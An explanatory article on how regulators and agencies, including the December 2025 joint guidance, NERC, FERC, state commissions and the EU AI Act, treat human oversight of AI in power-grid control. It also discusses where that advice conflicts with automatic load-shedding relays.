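### The December 2025 joint guidance

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, published the joint guidance on 3 December 2025. The guidance is voluntary and covers operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

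CISA and its partners distinguish between AI that recommends actions and AI that takes them. Staff can put a recommendation through the checks they already use for other changes. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can grow before operators notice them. They advise infrastructure owners to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, which is weaker than a ban. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest safety thresholds, independent sensors or other points at which a person can step in.

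The agencies cite both safety and AI's delays as reasons for keeping a person in the loop. AI software can be too slow or irregular for some industrial processes, but a person is even slower. In an emergency that lasts seconds, conventional automation is therefore a better remedy for slow AI than a person is.

Official advice on failsafes is that AI-enabled processes should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that owners should set thresholds in advance for when this happens. Emergency plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should also practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading.

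The guidance's firmest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the advice would cover a language model that decides whether to disconnect an overheating transformer, but not one that drafts a maintenance report.

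The guidance does not forbid all AI at equipment level. Its examples include small trained models that already run on some modern industrial controllers, for tasks such as balancing load and maintaining a known safe state. These models may act too fast for anyone to approve each step. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety certification such equipment needs.

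### NERC, FERC and the states

In its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, NERC says the operator should have the final input. This could mean that nothing happens until the operator approves it, or only that the operator's decision prevails in a disagreement with the software. Only the second reading would let a system act by default when the operator doesn't respond. The white paper is advisory, so NERC cannot penalise a company for ignoring it.

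One of NERC's mandatory standards, PER-003, already requires certified people in the main real-time operating positions, so a company could not simply leave those positions to an agent. The standard does not specify which actions these people must approve.

The standards bind companies, and according to Mondaq, a company can face penalties even for an unintentional violation. It is unclear whether regulators would treat a violation caused by AI exactly like one caused by a person, but a company probably could not escape a penalty by blaming software it had chosen to install. The security standards also require a company to control and document changes to critical systems, which is difficult if a supplier updates its model often.

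FERC, the US energy regulator, has also acted on AI's demand for electricity. On 16 July 2026, it ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads by the end of the year, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). The order addresses sudden changes in these loads' demand and does not regulate AI in control rooms.

State regulators have begun by asking utilities what AI they use. Arizona opened a formal inquiry into AI in forecasting, procurement and planning at electric, gas and water companies. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The first reports are due within 60 days, and the commission will use them to decide what rules it needs. The order covers gas, water and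 electricity (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). The uses that WXXI News mentions, such as inspecting facilities, modelling outages and serving customers, are very different from emergency control.

Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked for a similar review in October 2026. According to Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, their petition cites statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the petition seeks details of each system, including the level of human oversight.

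Such reports could show whether any utility already lets a learned controller switch equipment without approval. But companies use "human in the loop" to mean different things, so regulators would learn more by asking what each system does when nobody responds.

### Automatic schemes that act without approval

Some of this advice, if taken literally, conflicts with protection that has worked without human approval for decades. If an operator had to give the final input before every load-shedding action, a Texas company could not disconnect customers within the required two-thirds of a second, and a European company would break the rule against deliberate delay in automatic load shedding. Those requirements are binding and the advice is not, so the relays would have to keep acting without approval.

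The joint guidance's advice to keep humans in the loop is presumably not meant to slow down relays, but the guidance's definitions leave some doubt. They count conventional control programs and some industrial safety systems as AI that does not learn. The guidance focuses on learned systems and language models, but says owners may apply it to other automation too. An owner who applied the human-in-the-loop advice to a load-shedding relay would delay the relay and make the grid less safe. The guidance treats conventional automation as a fallback, which suggests a narrower reading.

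| Text | Binding? | Load-shedding relay with a fixed setting | Learned controller that sheds load |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for electricity | Not covered | Probably high-risk; people must be able to override and stop it |
| Joint guidance | No | Not its focus, but an owner may apply it | Limit its use without a human in the loop; almost certainly no language models |
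| NERC white paper | No | Already acts without an operator's input | The operator should have the final input |
| New York's order | Yes | Probably not covered | The utility must report it |

The EU rules give companies a reason to prefer fixed settings. After the Iberian blackout, investigators recommended automatic control of the reactors that lower voltage. If a Spanish company sets them to connect at a fixed voltage, the AI Act does not apply. If it trains a neural network to do the same job, the high-risk rules will probably require documentation, logs and human oversight. The extra work is reasonable for a controller that is harder to predict, but it may discourage companies from using one that would do the job better.

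A load-shedding scheme can also combine fixed relay settings with a learned model. The model might predict each morning which districts will export solar power, and choose which relays to block at noon. If the frequency then fell to 59.3 Hz, the remaining relays would act by their fixed settings, but the model would have influenced who lost power. An operator cannot approve the trip in the half second available, but she would have hours to check and approve the morning's list. That would give her the final input on the learned part without slowing the relays.
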